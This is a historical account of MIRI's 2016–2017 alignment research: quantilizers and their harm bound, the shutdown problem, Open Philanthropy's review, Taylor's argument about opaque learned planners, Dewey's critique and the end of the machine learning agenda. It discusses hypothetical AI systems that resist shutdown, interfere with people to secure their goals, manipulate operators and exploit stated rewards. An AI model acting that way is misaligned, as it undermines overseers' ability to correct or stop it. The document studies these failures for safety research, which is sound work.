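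The agenda's last item was averting instrumental incentives, the reasons almost any goal gives a system to gather resources and avoid interference. This item included the shutdown problem from the 2014 agenda. A system that earns a reward for shutting down on request has an incentive to make people request it. Some researchers hoped that a system unsure of its own goal would defer to the people who knew it. Taylor and colleagues replied that the incentives would return as soon as such a system became confidently wrong about what people wanted.

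### Quantilizers

The remaining problem, mild optimization, is how to build a system that does not try too hard to achieve its goal. In her talk, Taylor imagined a robot that has a 99.9 percent chance of making a sandwich if it just walks over and makes one. The main risk is that somebody switches it off. The robot might raise its chance to 99.9999 percent by preventing that, so a robot built to maximize its chance of success has a reason to interfere with people.

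Taylor and colleagues pointed out that an obvious remedy, letting the system stop at the first plan that is good enough, may still produce an extreme plan. If the goal is a 99.9 percent chance of making at least 1,234,567 paper clips, the first plan the system considers might be to make as many as is physically possible, which would meet the goal.

Taylor had suggested an alternative, the quantilizer, in a workshop paper summarized in MIRI's blog post *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the plans a human would be likely to make. It ranks them by how well they are expected to achieve the goal, keeps the best fraction *q* (the best tenth if *q* is 0.1), and picks one of these at random. Strange plans are rare among those a human would make, so the quantilizer seldom picks one, even if it ranks such plans highly.

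Taylor proved a limit on the harm this can do, and the proof is short. Let γ(*a*) be the probability of plan *a* in the trusted distribution. The plans that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of *q*, so it divides each one's probability by *q* to make them add up to 1. It gives every other plan probability 0. If *Q*(*a*) is the probability that the quantilizer picks plan *a*, then for every plan

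*Q*(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*)/*q*.

(A plan on the borderline receives only the probability that is left over, which is smaller.) Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that plan *a* would do, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all plans gives

Σ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ γ(*a*) *c*(*a*).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the trusted distribution's expected harm. The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution. This bound holds even if the designers do not know which plans are harmful or what kind of harm to look for.

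For example, suppose a trusted trader might make any of 1,000 plans for earning money on the stock market, all equally likely. One of them would cause a crash that costs other people $1 billion. Nobody knows this, and the program that ranks the plans considers only profit. If the harmful plan is also the most profitable, the results are as follows:

| How the system chooses | Chance of the harmful plan | Expected harm |
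|---|---|---|
| As the trader would | 1 in 1,000 | $1 million |
| 0.1-quantilizer (best 100 plans) | 1 in 100 | $10 million |
| 0.01-quantilizer (best 10 plans) | 1 in 10 | $100 million |
| Always the most profitable plan | Certain | $1 billion |

With *q* = 0.1, the expected harm is exactly 10 times the trader's, which is the most the proof allows. If the harmful plan were not among the best 100, the quantilizer would never pick it.

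Taylor also showed that no other method does better under the same limit. To guarantee at most 10 times the trader's expected harm, no matter which plans are harmful, a system must never make any plan more than 10 times as likely as the trader would, because that plan might account for all the harm. A 0.1-quantilizer earns the most possible within this limit because it starts with the best plans and makes each one 10 times as likely as the trader would, until the probabilities add up to 1.

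Taylor and colleagues called the method's heavy dependence on the trusted distribution its main problem. A random plan from the best 1 percent has to be good enough to do the job, while a random plan from the whole distribution still has to be safe. If only one in a million human plans would cure a disease, *q* has to be about a millionth, and the guarantee then allows a million times the usual harm. The risk also grows with repetition, because a 0.1-quantilizer can make a bad choice 10 times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution, and a bad sequence of three separate choices 1,000 times as likely. The later post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers taking the trusted distribution from a language model trained on human writing, and concludes that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous than that model to the same extent that it becomes more powerful.

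Another limit is the assumption that hidden effects are never good. Suppose half of the trader's plans do $1 million of hidden harm and the other half do $1 million of hidden good. The trader's average harm is then zero. But the most profitable tenth of the plans may all be harmful, in which case the quantilizer's expected harm is $1 million, and no multiple of the trader's average harm can bound it. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proved that a weaker guarantee holds if the hidden good has an upper limit, and that quantilizers have no guarantee if both the good and the harm are unlimited.

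Carey, who had by then moved from MIRI to Oxford, also tested the method with small trained networks on three simulated tasks. In one, a pinball player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. He compared quantilizers with programs that imitated all the human players and with programs that maximized the stated reward. In all three tasks, the maximizers exploited the stated reward and did badly at what the designer wanted. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers every time, but only one, a 0.01-quantilizer controlling a hopping robot, clearly did better than imitation.

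### Theory about learners that nobody had built

Carey's experiments came three years after the agenda, and MIRI's own work in 2016 was quite different. In his August strategy post, Soares described the aim of the new program as "formal models and theoretical tools" for highly capable systems similar to those of the time. Taylor and colleagues surveyed other people's experiments and asked what somebody could prove, but did not train any networks for their paper. They had in mind guarantees that a system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period, a standard they admitted may seem extreme for ordinary uses of machine learning. They did suggest some experiments, such as building video games with deliberate glitches and testing which learners could score well without using the glitches.

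The research that Taylor described in her talk is a good example. She was studying a learner whose beliefs about the world are wrong in some unknown way. Let *B*(*f*) be the probability it gives to a possible rule *f*, and *P*(*f*) the probability it ought to give. She assumed that, for some number *k* and every rule,

*B*(*f*) ≥ *P*(*f*)/*k*.

The learner may underestimate a true probability, but never by more than a factor of *k*. This is the quantilizer's inequality in another setting. If *k* is 100 and the learner believes that an action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the real chance is at most one in 10,000. Taylor wanted to know when such a learner could perform almost as well as one with the right beliefs. Her first results were encouraging for some cases, but she had not finished the work.

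By the autumn, MIRI (2016) had reported a second machine learning workshop and a theoretical post, "Bias-Detecting Online Learners", which Taylor listed as a continuation of the same work. Soares's August post also invited applications from people with "strong mathematical intuitions" and mentioned an opening for a type theorist (a specialist in a branch of logic used to check proofs), but no opening for someone to train networks. The new program therefore changed which systems half of the team studied, but its methods stayed close to those of the older agenda.

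"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Amodei, Chris Olah, Steinhardt, Christiano and two others had published in June, discussed several of the same problems as Taylor's group but proposed studying them by experiment in current systems. Taylor's group covered less explored topics and looked for solutions that would still work for far more capable machines.

The new agenda was more closely related to MIRI's older one. In 2014, the older agenda had already included learning from ambiguous examples, under value specification, and averting the incentive to avoid shutdown, under error tolerance. The new agenda left out most of the old one's largest part, the theory of highly reliable agents, which the other half of the team continued to work on. Different people also led the two programs. *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*, a question session that MIRI held that autumn, lists Soares as the primary author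 of the older agenda and Taylor as the primary author of the new one.

In July, Bensinger explained why MIRI was pursuing both agendas. The new one would help more if advanced AI came relatively soon and developed fairly directly from current machine learning, while the agent foundations work did not depend on that assumption. He added that a formal theory of reliable reasoning might provide very strong guarantees about advanced AI, at a time when "the most successful machine learning techniques are often poorly understood", and that alignment would be much harder without it. This connects the poor understanding of machine learning with the value of MIRI's theoretical work, as the choice claim requires. However, Bensinger was explaining why the theory was still worth having, and he did not say that MIRI had originally chosen it for this reason.

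That autumn, someone who favored the work replied in an online discussion under *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*. The writer called the scenario behind AAMLS "relatively pessimistic", because there might be little time before AGI and the technology might not be "much more principled than modern-day deep learning systems". The writer thought an AGI made of something like neural networks would be bad news, but was still "somewhat optimistic" that people could achieve good outcomes in some such scenarios.

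## The case made to funders and critics in late 2016 and 2017

In September 2016, MIRI (2016) announced its largest grant to date, $500,000 from Open Philanthropy for work on both of its research agendas. Open Philanthropy also published a long explanation of why it hadn't given more. Its advisers had studied MIRI's papers and generally doubted that the research would be crucial for making AI safe. Over the next year, MIRI's staff had to defend their choice of problems to people who already took the danger of AI seriously. In doing so, they wrote more directly than before about the shortcomings of existing machine learning.

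### A review of five results

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer staff. MIRI sent five, all from highly reliable agent design (HRAD). Four dealt with logical uncertainty, including the then-unpublished work on logical induction. The fifth was about getting a theorem prover to reason about itself. Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei were technical advisers, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student were outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research might make advanced AI safer.

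The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", although one admired the paper on the theorem prover. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It also concluded, more tentatively, that the agent foundations agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it might support. The advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy added that almost nobody at MIRI except Taylor had practical experience with machine learning.

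Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years. It settled on a smaller sum because it was unsure of its assessment, and because MIRI had worked on the alignment problem when very few others did. It also thought the new machine learning agenda might turn out better than the old one, the only one it had reviewed in detail. Christiano, who had thought about these questions longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

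The verdict on quality is weaker evidence than the size of the review suggests. Soares had told Open Philanthropy in advance that he gave one of the papers only an 8 percent chance of impressing outside reviewers on its own, and another 20 percent. The two papers described different abilities that a mathematical reasoner should have. One is respecting logical connections, so that if one conjecture would imply another, the reasoner never considers the second less likely than the first. The other is noticing patterns, for example that about a tenth of the digits of pi so far are sevens. Soares wrote that the obvious way to get either ability ruled out the other, and that the impressive step was recognizing this conflict, because it led to logical induction. The reviewers were mostly judging how hard the proofs were, and one proof had taken less than a week.

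The advisers' view of deep learning is more relevant to the deliberate-bet defense. They had told MIRI that its research would help least if AGI came from neural networks. If MIRI had chosen the research to avoid neural networks, it could have answered that this was intentional.

### A small target in a large space

Soares gave a similar answer in October, in a post asking donors for $750,000. He used the disagreement with Open Philanthropy to explain what was distinctive about MIRI. They disagreed partly because MIRI was relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced AI without new paradigms "more theoretically principled than present-day machine learning techniques".

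He asked readers to picture all possible smarter-than-human AI systems as a very large and varied space. Only a small region of it contains designs that people could align, and the systems that are actually aligned occupy a smaller region still. Suppose, for example, that engineers have given two AIs the same wrong goal. In the first, the goal is a labeled part of the program and every plan depends on it, so the engineers can find the mistake and correct it. The second is a huge trained network that has acquired the goal somewhere among its weights, and nobody knows where. Neither system is aligned, but the engineers have a much better chance of aligning the first. (Soares didn't say that every trained network lies outside the alignable region.)

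Soares thought the most important thing an additional alignment researcher could do was help get the first generally intelligent systems into the alignable region. He thought turning an alignable design into an aligned one might be just as hard and important, but he expected the wider research community to be better at that part. He doubted that the first systems would be alignable unless researchers had a fairly principled understanding of how the systems reason and how that reasoning serves the goals people intend. He wrote that most of MIRI's work was "therefore aimed at seeding the field with ideas" that might lead other researchers toward alignable designs.

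Under this plan, MIRI could succeed without building an AI itself. If developers pick at random from 20 promising designs and only one is alignable, they have a 5 percent chance of picking it. If theoretical research inspires five more equally promising designs, all alignable, the chance of picking an alignable one rises to 6 in 25, or 24 percent. But if the new designs are much slower or more expensive, developers may ignore them, which would leave the chance at 5 percent. The plan therefore depends on clearer designs that can compete with the opaque ones.

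This post comes closer to the deliberate-bet defense than anything MIRI had published before. Soares used the word "therefore" to link the danger of poorly understood systems to MIRI's selection of research, which is the explicit link the choice claim requires. He supported the alternative claim just as clearly, because he wanted the first developers of general AI to work with techniques "more understandable and reliable than what's possible in AI today". In 2015 he had told donors that MIRI's tools would help whatever the architecture, but he now hoped the research would change which architecture people used.

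Still, he objected mainly to a lack of theory, as he had in the 2014 agenda, and named machine learning in general rather than neural networks. He also said that MIRI differed from others in focusing more on how systems reason and plan than on their goals or environments. Another difference was that MIRI avoided problems that academic and industry researchers were well placed to solve, so the old argument from crowding was still part of the explanation.

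Soares wrote in October 2016 that MIRI had not yet written up most of these ideas and that people had only recently begun to discuss them much. He may have held them for years, but the post is evidence of MIRI's reasons at that time, almost two years after it published the agenda.

The claim about the odds has little support. Soares was pessimistic about aligning AI by current methods, but this doesn't mean he expected MIRI's own attempt to fail. He had set the institute a goal for 2020, a version of AIXI that is part of the world it reasons about. He called this goal very ambitious, and he called logical induction a promising step toward it.

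A reader named Gregory was unconvinced and thought the most likely explanation for the poor review was that MIRI was studying the wrong problems or not doing much good research. If even Dewey couldn't see the value of the work after 100 hours, he wrote, MIRI began to look more like a mystical tradition than a research group. He bet another reader, Carl Shulman, $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favorable.

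Soares admitted that he had explained himself badly. Dewey had wanted to know what specific failure would occur in an advanced AI if its programmers didn't understand logical uncertainty. Soares had tried to answer, when he should have said that MIRI mostly didn't choose research to prevent particular failures.

### Answers from the staff

When MIRI researchers took questions on 12 October, someone asked how MIRI could cover every kind of AI, including symbolic systems and deep learning. Taylor answered that they used several strategies. They looked for ideas that work in any paradigm, for example by asking how people could safely use a very powerful learning system without knowing how it works inside. They prioritized the kinds of AI that seemed most promising, and she thought deep learning looked more promising than the old symbolic methods. They also tried to work out what good reasoning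 consists of and then design algorithms that reason that way, as people sometimes do when they invent a new paradigm. Soares largely agreed with her.

Only MIRI's attempt to design better algorithms fits the defense that it avoided neural networks as a deliberate bet. Taylor presented that attempt as one of several strategies for an uncertain future, and another of those strategies led MIRI toward neural networks.

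Taylor also shared Open Philanthropy's view that transformative AI had more than a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, and confirmed that MIRI had designed the machine learning agenda with that possibility in mind. Her statements support the expectation claim for 2016, as did her announcement of the agenda in May.

Another participant assumed that MIRI was trying to prove that an AI would behave well. Soares replied that he didn't expect anyone to prove much about how an AGI would work in practice, and that MIRI was pushing toward systems that reason in a "principled and understandable" way. He worried most that people would learn how to build misaligned AGI well before they learned how to build aligned AGI. His top priority was to make sure people could align the first AGI designs at all. He also identified an important disagreement with Christiano about how hard alignment would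 be without a correct theory of how a system does its abstract reasoning.

But when someone asked what would make the staff give up on MIRI, Soares returned to the argument from crowding. He would think MIRI less important if he came to believe that academia and industry would do all the necessary research anyway. He might also leave if he learned that MIRI's approach was doomed and its skills weren't worth using for something else. He didn't say whether he would reconsider if neural networks turned out to be easier to understand than he had feared, although if MIRI's approach was a deliberate bet, this would remove much of the reason for it.

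One questioner recalled that two years earlier MIRI had described its chances of success as "medium". Soares said that in 2015 he had named five big open problems and would have been thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. Garrabrant had since made serious progress on two or perhaps three. Without results of that quality, Soares would have lost confidence in MIRI's approach, and in 2015 this had seemed a real possibility. He had therefore taken the risk of failure seriously, but the defense does not require odds as high as "medium".

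In the discussion under Soares's October post, a reader asked what research MIRI was doing for less optimistic scenarios. Soares answered that little of it was public yet, and that MIRI's public output on this subject lagged behind its private research. This caveat applies to all evidence drawn from MIRI's publications.

### Reasoning that designers don't understand

Over the winter, Taylor worked out the argument for HRAD more carefully, after conversations with Soares and the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) recommended her post as an account of the program's key motivations.

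Taylor divided an AI system's reasoning into two levels. Top-level reasoning is what the designers understand, such as a familiar learning algorithm. Subsystem reasoning is whatever that algorithm produces that the designers, by default, don't understand. For example, the designers of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, understood how it searched through possible moves and how it trained a network by playing against itself. They didn't understand how the trained network recognized a good move, a process that may have involved some kind of prediction of what would follow. Krueger had drawn much the same distinction in his 2015 comment.

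Taylor's argument has five steps:

1. The first AI systems powerful enough to decide humanity's future will be good at planning, in the sense of choosing actions by predicting their consequences.
2. If AI development continues on its default path, designers won't have built this ability into the top level.
3. The ability will therefore arise in a subsystem that nobody understands.
4. A subsystem that plans well will probably have acquired a more or less random goal.
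5. The first such systems will therefore pursue goals that people don't share, with catastrophic results.

The fourth step is the least obvious. Suppose a program learns to play video games by trying thousands of strategies, keeping those that score well and combining them. After a long search, the winning strategy is a planner. Its goal might be to get points, to reach the next level, or to see a certain pattern on the screen that always appeared when the score went up. Each of these goals would have produced high scores in training, so the search can't distinguish them, but they could lead to very different behavior elsewhere.

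Taylor thought Solomonoff's predictor would have the same problem as neural networks. With enough computing power, some of the programs it runs would contain reasoners with goals of their own, and she expected these reasoners to dominate its predictions. A person can understand every line of Solomonoff's definition without understanding these reasoners.

Taylor listed four ways to avoid the catastrophe, which make different assumptions about what AGI will consist of:

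| Approach | What people would do | Could AGI still be ordinary machine learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | Leave the general planning to humans and use AI as a tool | Yes |
| Reliance on the top level | Hope that the algorithms people understand remain better planners than anything inside them | Yes |
| A theory of good reasoning | Discover a simple core of good planning and build AI on it | No, unless the field adopts the new theory |
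| Aligning a messy AI | Find a way to align a system whose planning happens in a subsystem | Yes; this was Christiano's program |

According to Taylor, HRAD's main purpose was to find the simple core of good reasoning and "ensure that AI is developed through this paradigm". This is almost exactly the alternative claim. But her warning applies only if the default methods can produce a highly capable system without a new theory. Someone who thought neural networks couldn't produce such a system would have had much less reason to worry about what they might contain.

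In the comments, Soares corrected one detail. Taylor had written as if any highly capable AI would have to contain the simple core. Soares thought instead that people who understood good reasoning would be better able to design an AGI that does its important reasoning "in transparent boxes rather than black boxes". He said he would be considerably less worried if he thought nobody could build a highly capable AI without this understanding, but he expected that people could, and that the results would be much harder to align.

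These comments support the opacity, expectation and alternative claims, though Soares still didn't name neural networks. They also sound different from his 2015 reply to Cannell, in which he expected the builders of an AGI to understand it. He may have become less confident of this over the next year and a half.

The choice claim is weaker. The danger of black boxes could explain why MIRI wanted a new paradigm, but not why it looked for one in problems like the prisoner's dilemma. Taylor admitted that nobody had cleanly argued that decision theory and MIRI's other topics were the right way to study good reasoning. One could instead study how to train systems that plan with a learned model of the world. She thought the focus on MIRI's problems rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to defend explicitly.

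Cotton-Barratt was most skeptical of the first step. AlphaGo predicts the consequences of moves but has no conception of consequences in the physical world, and he thought the first very powerful AIs might also plan only within certain domains. Another reader fully expected the subsystems to be smarter than the top level, but doubted that they would contain a simple core. He expected a pile of hacks too complicated to describe briefly. If so, a theory of ideal reasoning might not help much in understanding them.

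### Dewey's critique

Dewey (2017), who by then led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, explained his reservations about highly reliable agent design (HRAD) in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. He had often struggled to get clear reasons for HRAD from his conversations with MIRI. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for it, but none seemed both persuasive and faithful to MIRI's views, so he returned to a simple one. People may be unable to intervene once an advanced AI becomes capable enough. If they lack a satisfying account of how it should reason and decide, they will make many mistakes in designing it, and even minor mistakes could be catastrophic. They should therefore start by understanding what they are doing.

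He saw this as an argument for basic science, which had often uncovered important truths that nobody could have predicted. Unlike Taylor's argument, Dewey's version doesn't include the claim that machine learning produces planners nobody understands. It would apply equally to a hand-written AI based on a faulty theory.

Dewey agreed that AIXI and similar theories were unsatisfying, mostly for the reasons MIRI gave. He doubted that better theories of the same type would describe real systems. He knew of no case in which researchers had used a complete set of axioms for an AI system to find or fix a problem in it, and AIXI did not seem to have been applicable to real systems. Mathematicians might be able to describe a neural network as an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor, but he thought the description might be too remote from the network's workings to show how it could fail. The mismatch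 between theory and real systems would be worse if AGI came soon and resembled the machine learning of the time.

He was also troubled that so few AI researchers supported HRAD, while several had taken up other problems that MIRI proposed, such as getting an AI to accept correction. He considered whether social reasons might explain the lack of support. He believed MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had championed it, probably for social reasons. But a few philosophers who had studied the decision theory seriously thought well of it, and he had no comparable evidence for HRAD from AI researchers.

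Given these two doubts, Dewey gave HRAD about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI, assuming the research matured and little other alignment work took place. He lowered this to about 10 percent because he expected other work to succeed. He was most hopeful about training systems to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval, an approach he drew largely from Christiano. He argued that a system is unlikely to reach a very harmful decision if people approve of each step in its reasoning, and that it could also learn to consult people when it was unsure whether they would approve.

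This approach doesn't require a perfect model of human values. Christiano had compared the right values to a point inside a large crater. An AI that lands anywhere in the crater knows enough to ask people what they want and not to manipulate them, and it can move toward the center from there. Soares's picture of a small region in a vast space suggests that getting close isn't enough. However, he was describing designs, while Christiano was describing what a system has learned about people.

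Dewey noted that MIRI might largely agree with him about whether HRAD would apply to early AGI, and that the main difference might be that MIRI had less faith in the other approaches. Much of his 10 percent came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't look like the machine learning of 2017. He treated that possibility as something to forecast, whereas Soares had told donors in October that MIRI hoped to bring it about.

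### The replies to Dewey

Soares thought Dewey's summary was decent but wanted to rephrase the point about minor mistakes. He meant early design choices that make the finished system very hard to align. His example was the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of recording its length at the beginning. A program that copies text may therefore run past the space set aside for it and overwrite other memory, and this was still a major source of security flaws decades later.

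He didn't think an AGI's code had to be free of bugs. He thought a serious flaw would more likely leave a careful team unable to build AGI at all, or unable to fix a system it knew was misaligned in a reasonable time, than lead to catastrophe. He thought that late in development, a team would have particular trouble improvising a way to direct the system's reasoning at the right problems.

Soares defended the work on logical uncertainty by arguing that any system reasoning realistically about the physical world has to deal with it. As in 2015, he hoped the theory would be as useful to machine learning as probability theory already was. In this reply he didn't repeat what he had written in October about moving the field toward more understandable designs.

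One reader, very probably Wei Dai, argued in a comment that HRAD might allow people to push mainstream research "away from opaque designs". The commenter was comparing HRAD with Christiano's approach, in which an AI that answers to a human overseer has to compete with AIs whose owners don't care about safety. Those owners can use any opaque technique that works, but a careful team can't simply copy what an opaque system does, because it doesn't know whether the copy would be safe. The commenter's point was that if mainstream research moved away from opaque designs, the careful team would no longer have to compete with them.

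A reader, not MIRI, wrote this one-sentence statement of the deliberate bet, which gives opacity as the reason. Someone else replied that neither HRAD nor Christiano's approach was at all likely to achieve this. He had the impression that MIRI was more optimistic because it expected fundamental insights to produce AI that was simply better, much as Pearl's methods had improved on earlier ones. He thought MIRI had not given very good arguments for this expectation. His impression counts against the odds claim, and his objection concerns whether clearer designs can compete, which the whole plan depends on.

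Christiano pointed out that opacity would also be a problem in MIRI's own theories. Solomonoff's predictor and logical induction could both fail in ways similar to trained networks. He thought the plausible remedies were to inspect the hypotheses such a system considers or to rule out the dangerous ones, and that both would probably help with ordinary machine learning too. He suggested working on the difficulties that MIRI's theories share with machine learning, rather than on problems like decision theory.

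Sotala offered Dewey a more modest defense, based on software in which several programs use the same data. Suppose two programs each add $10 to an account that holds $100. If both read the balance before either has changed it, both write $110, and $10 disappears. To prevent such errors, engineers use temporal logic, a precise language for describing what a system will do over time. They can specify, for example, that every program that needs the account will eventually get access to it. Such specifications cover only part of the design, but they help people avoid mistakes and check the finished software. Sotala thought HRAD might do the same for part of an AI. This is one of two uses of theory that Rice and Manheim later distinguished. It has to cover only some of what the builder wants, and it doesn't require MIRI to replace machine learning.

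Some readers questioned how neutral Open Philanthropy's judgment was. One noted that all four of its technical advisers either had a background in machine learning or favored an approach to alignment based on it. Another reader replied that Christiano had started out pursuing MIRI's approach and knew it about as well as anyone outside the institute.

Open Philanthropy soon increased its funding. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was that a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had reviewed logical induction very positively. Most of the advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy skeptical of MIRI's research, but it now saw a stronger case that the work had a real chance of being extremely valuable, partly because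 it was so different from everyone else's. Gregory conceded his bet, and Shulman had him send the $1,000 to MIRI.

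## Why the machine learning agenda was set aside in 2017

In spring 2017, MIRI told its supporters that AGI might arrive sooner than its senior staff had thought, and was more likely to resemble the machine learning of the time. MIRI nevertheless did less work on the AAMLS agenda, which dealt with this kind of AGI. By late July, two of the three researchers who had planned to spend most of their time on the agenda had left.

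### A forecast that favored the agenda

MIRI published the new forecast in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017). MIRI noted that AI research was attracting more money and talent, and that the leading groups now openly aimed at AGI and looked more profitable. It also cited AlphaGo, whose methods had gone from losing to the weakest professional Go players to dominating the best within a few months. MIRI's staff were impressed by how few obstacles existing techniques had met, though they didn't think AlphaGo contained a great new idea. They concluded that matching human performance in other fields might take fewer conceptual breakthroughs than they had assumed.

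In 2017, MIRI's researchers on average gave AGI before 2035 a moderately higher probability than they had a year or two earlier, though they disagreed about dates and collectively still thought there was a good chance that nobody would have built it by then. This change also led them to put more weight on cases where AGI "shares various features in common with present-day machine learning systems". That is stronger evidence for the claim that MIRI expected AGI to resemble current machine learning than the May 2016 announcement, in which Taylor called MIRI's general research agnostic on the question. But it only describes MIRI's views in 2017, and MIRI didn't say which features it meant.

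MIRI mentioned the AAMLS agenda only twice in the post, once when recalling its August 2016 priorities and once in a footnote. Its researchers were working on new questions about prediction and decision theory. MIRI also planned exploratory research that it would keep private until at least late 2017, partly because the results might help other people build AGI faster. It was still interested in machine learning, since it was hiring software engineers to build and test related safety ideas.

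The value of a research program depends on its chance of making progress as well as on what AGI will look like. Suppose one program is relevant only if AGI resembles current machine learning, and has a 5 percent chance of producing a useful result in a year. Another is relevant only if AGI is quite different, and has a 20 percent chance. If the probability that AGI resembles machine learning rises from 40 to 60 percent, the first program's chance of producing something both useful and relevant rises from 2 to 3 percent. The second program's chance falls from 12 to 8 percent, which is still much higher. MIRI published no such calculation, but it did publish scores for its progress.

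### MIRI's scores for its own research

The scores run from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress) and cover the topics of the 2014 agenda. AAMLS has no row of its own. According to the footnote, MIRI counted most AAMLS research as error tolerance (AI that lets people correct it) or value specification (getting an AI to learn what people want). Soares made the predictions for 2017 on 21 March.

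| Topic | 2015 predicted | 2015 actual | 2016 predicted | 2016 actual | 2017 predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and world-models | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

MIRI predicted modest progress on error tolerance and value specification for 2016, and fell short on both. It gave itself the top score that year for logical uncertainty, where Garrabrant and his colleagues had produced logical induction. When planning the next year's work, MIRI could see that its research on logical uncertainty was producing better results than its research in the other two areas.

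The scores are a rough measure, though. Each one reflects the largest single result in a topic, so ten modest results count no more than one. Soares's predictions also combined how hard he thought a topic was with how many hours people would spend on it, so a predicted 1 might mean that he expected the researchers to fail, or just that he expected few of them to try. Error tolerance had also scored 1 in 2015, before AAMLS existed, so the new agenda failed to improve the poor results there but didn't cause them.

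MIRI's predictions weren't very accurate either. It expected limited progress on Vingean reflection in 2016, then rated that year's progress a 4. MIRI also assigned these ratings itself. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had thought much less of the earlier papers on logical uncertainty, although an outside expert's praise for logical induction in 2017 gives some support to the 5 for 2016.

### Taylor's explanation

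Taylor, who led the agenda, gave a much fuller account in a personal statement. She made clear that she wasn't speaking for MIRI or for anyone else who had worked on the problems. Taylor (2017), in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, described her activities up to April, and Bensinger (2017), in *June 2017 Newsletter*, listed the post as new on 16 June, so she published it at some point between those dates. (She dated her work of January to April to 2016. She must have meant 2017, because these entries follow others for late 2016.)

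Taylor wrote that progress had been slow since the paper. She had developed some concrete ideas about ambiguity identification with Carey's help, but in hindsight this work looked like a dead end, though she wasn't highly confident. She and others had thought about many of the other problems and understood them slightly better, but this understanding was still vague and hadn't brought them closer to solutions.

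She thought the main reason was that the problems were very hard, which she blamed on how she had chosen them. She had picked problems that seemed important and plausibly solvable. For each, she could point to a flaw in an existing method and a vague reason to think a better one was possible, such as the fact that people do it differently. A hungry person, for example, wants a real sandwich, not a photograph of one. But knowing this doesn't tell a researcher how to start building a robot that wants the same thing.

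The agent foundations problems, by contrast, came from strong intuitions. Before anyone had found logical induction, for example, researchers could already have a strong sense that some method must work in the limit, as a reasoner gets more and more time to think. Taylor came to regard such intuitions as a better guide for choosing problems. She admitted that they can be wrong, but thought they usually have a definite model behind them, so a researcher who follows an intuition learns something even if it turns out to be wrong.

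By Taylor's account, then, much of AAMLS had never really passed the 2014 agenda's test of tractability.

### Problems without a standard for success

Taylor strongly preferred theory to experiments, which she called a personal bias that she might not recommend to the whole field. The AAMLS problems turned out to be poorly suited to pure theory. She thought this was probably because nobody had a clear mathematical idea of what a solution would look like.

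With Garrabrant's test for logical uncertainty, anyone who proposes a new reasoner can try to prove that it passes, and a critic can try to construct a trader that beats it.

Suppose a theorist wants to prove that a robot will put a sandwich in a room. She writes *S* for the statement that there is a sandwich in the room, and hopes to show that the robot will choose actions that make *S* likely. First she has to define *S*. If she defines it by the readings of the camera and the scale, a photograph and a rock will satisfy it. If she defines it by a variable in the robot's model of the world, she needs to know which variable stands for sandwiches, and a model that the robot has learned may not have one. If she stipulates that *S* means a real sandwich, she has given the original problem a symbol without solving it. Taylor wasn't sure that this problem had a recognizable mathematical statement.

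This explanation doesn't fit all eight problems equally well. The KWIK method has an exact standard for when a learner must ask for help, and Taylor had proved a limit on the harm a quantilizer can do. But KWIK dates from 2008, and Taylor's work on quantilizers came before the agenda, so neither counts as progress made under it. Ambiguity identification also had the clearest standard of success, but Taylor now suspected it was a dead end and didn't explain what had gone wrong.

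Because she preferred theory, the judgment that the work was difficult partly reflects who attempted it. A group that enjoyed experiments might have started with the glitchy video games suggested in the paper, but Open Philanthropy had noted that few people at MIRI had practical experience with machine learning. Carey later tested quantilizers with small networks, so experiments on at least one of the eight problems were possible.

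Taylor also thought the agenda depended unusually heavily on solving the hardest parts of alignment. Researchers were to assume they had a powerful learning system and then work out nearly everything else, including how to tell the system what to do. The agent foundations agenda left more of this for later. She had come to believe that several essential problems were philosophically as well as mathematically hard, so people who tried to formalize their current ideas would fail because those ideas were confused. She had trouble imagining even the premises or the conclusion of a satisfying proof that a system would be safe.

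She had also lost faith in one of the program's original attractions, its appeal to machine learning researchers. She now thought that people outside the alignment field were worse at telling good alignment research from bad, so trying to please them would push researchers toward worse work. She still saw a slight advantage in research that outsiders could follow, but no longer planned to choose problems on that basis. MIRI was moving in a similar direction. According to its strategy post, the publication of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had led MIRI to spend less time on outreach to AI researchers in general and more on working with people it knew at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind.

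### What Taylor did instead

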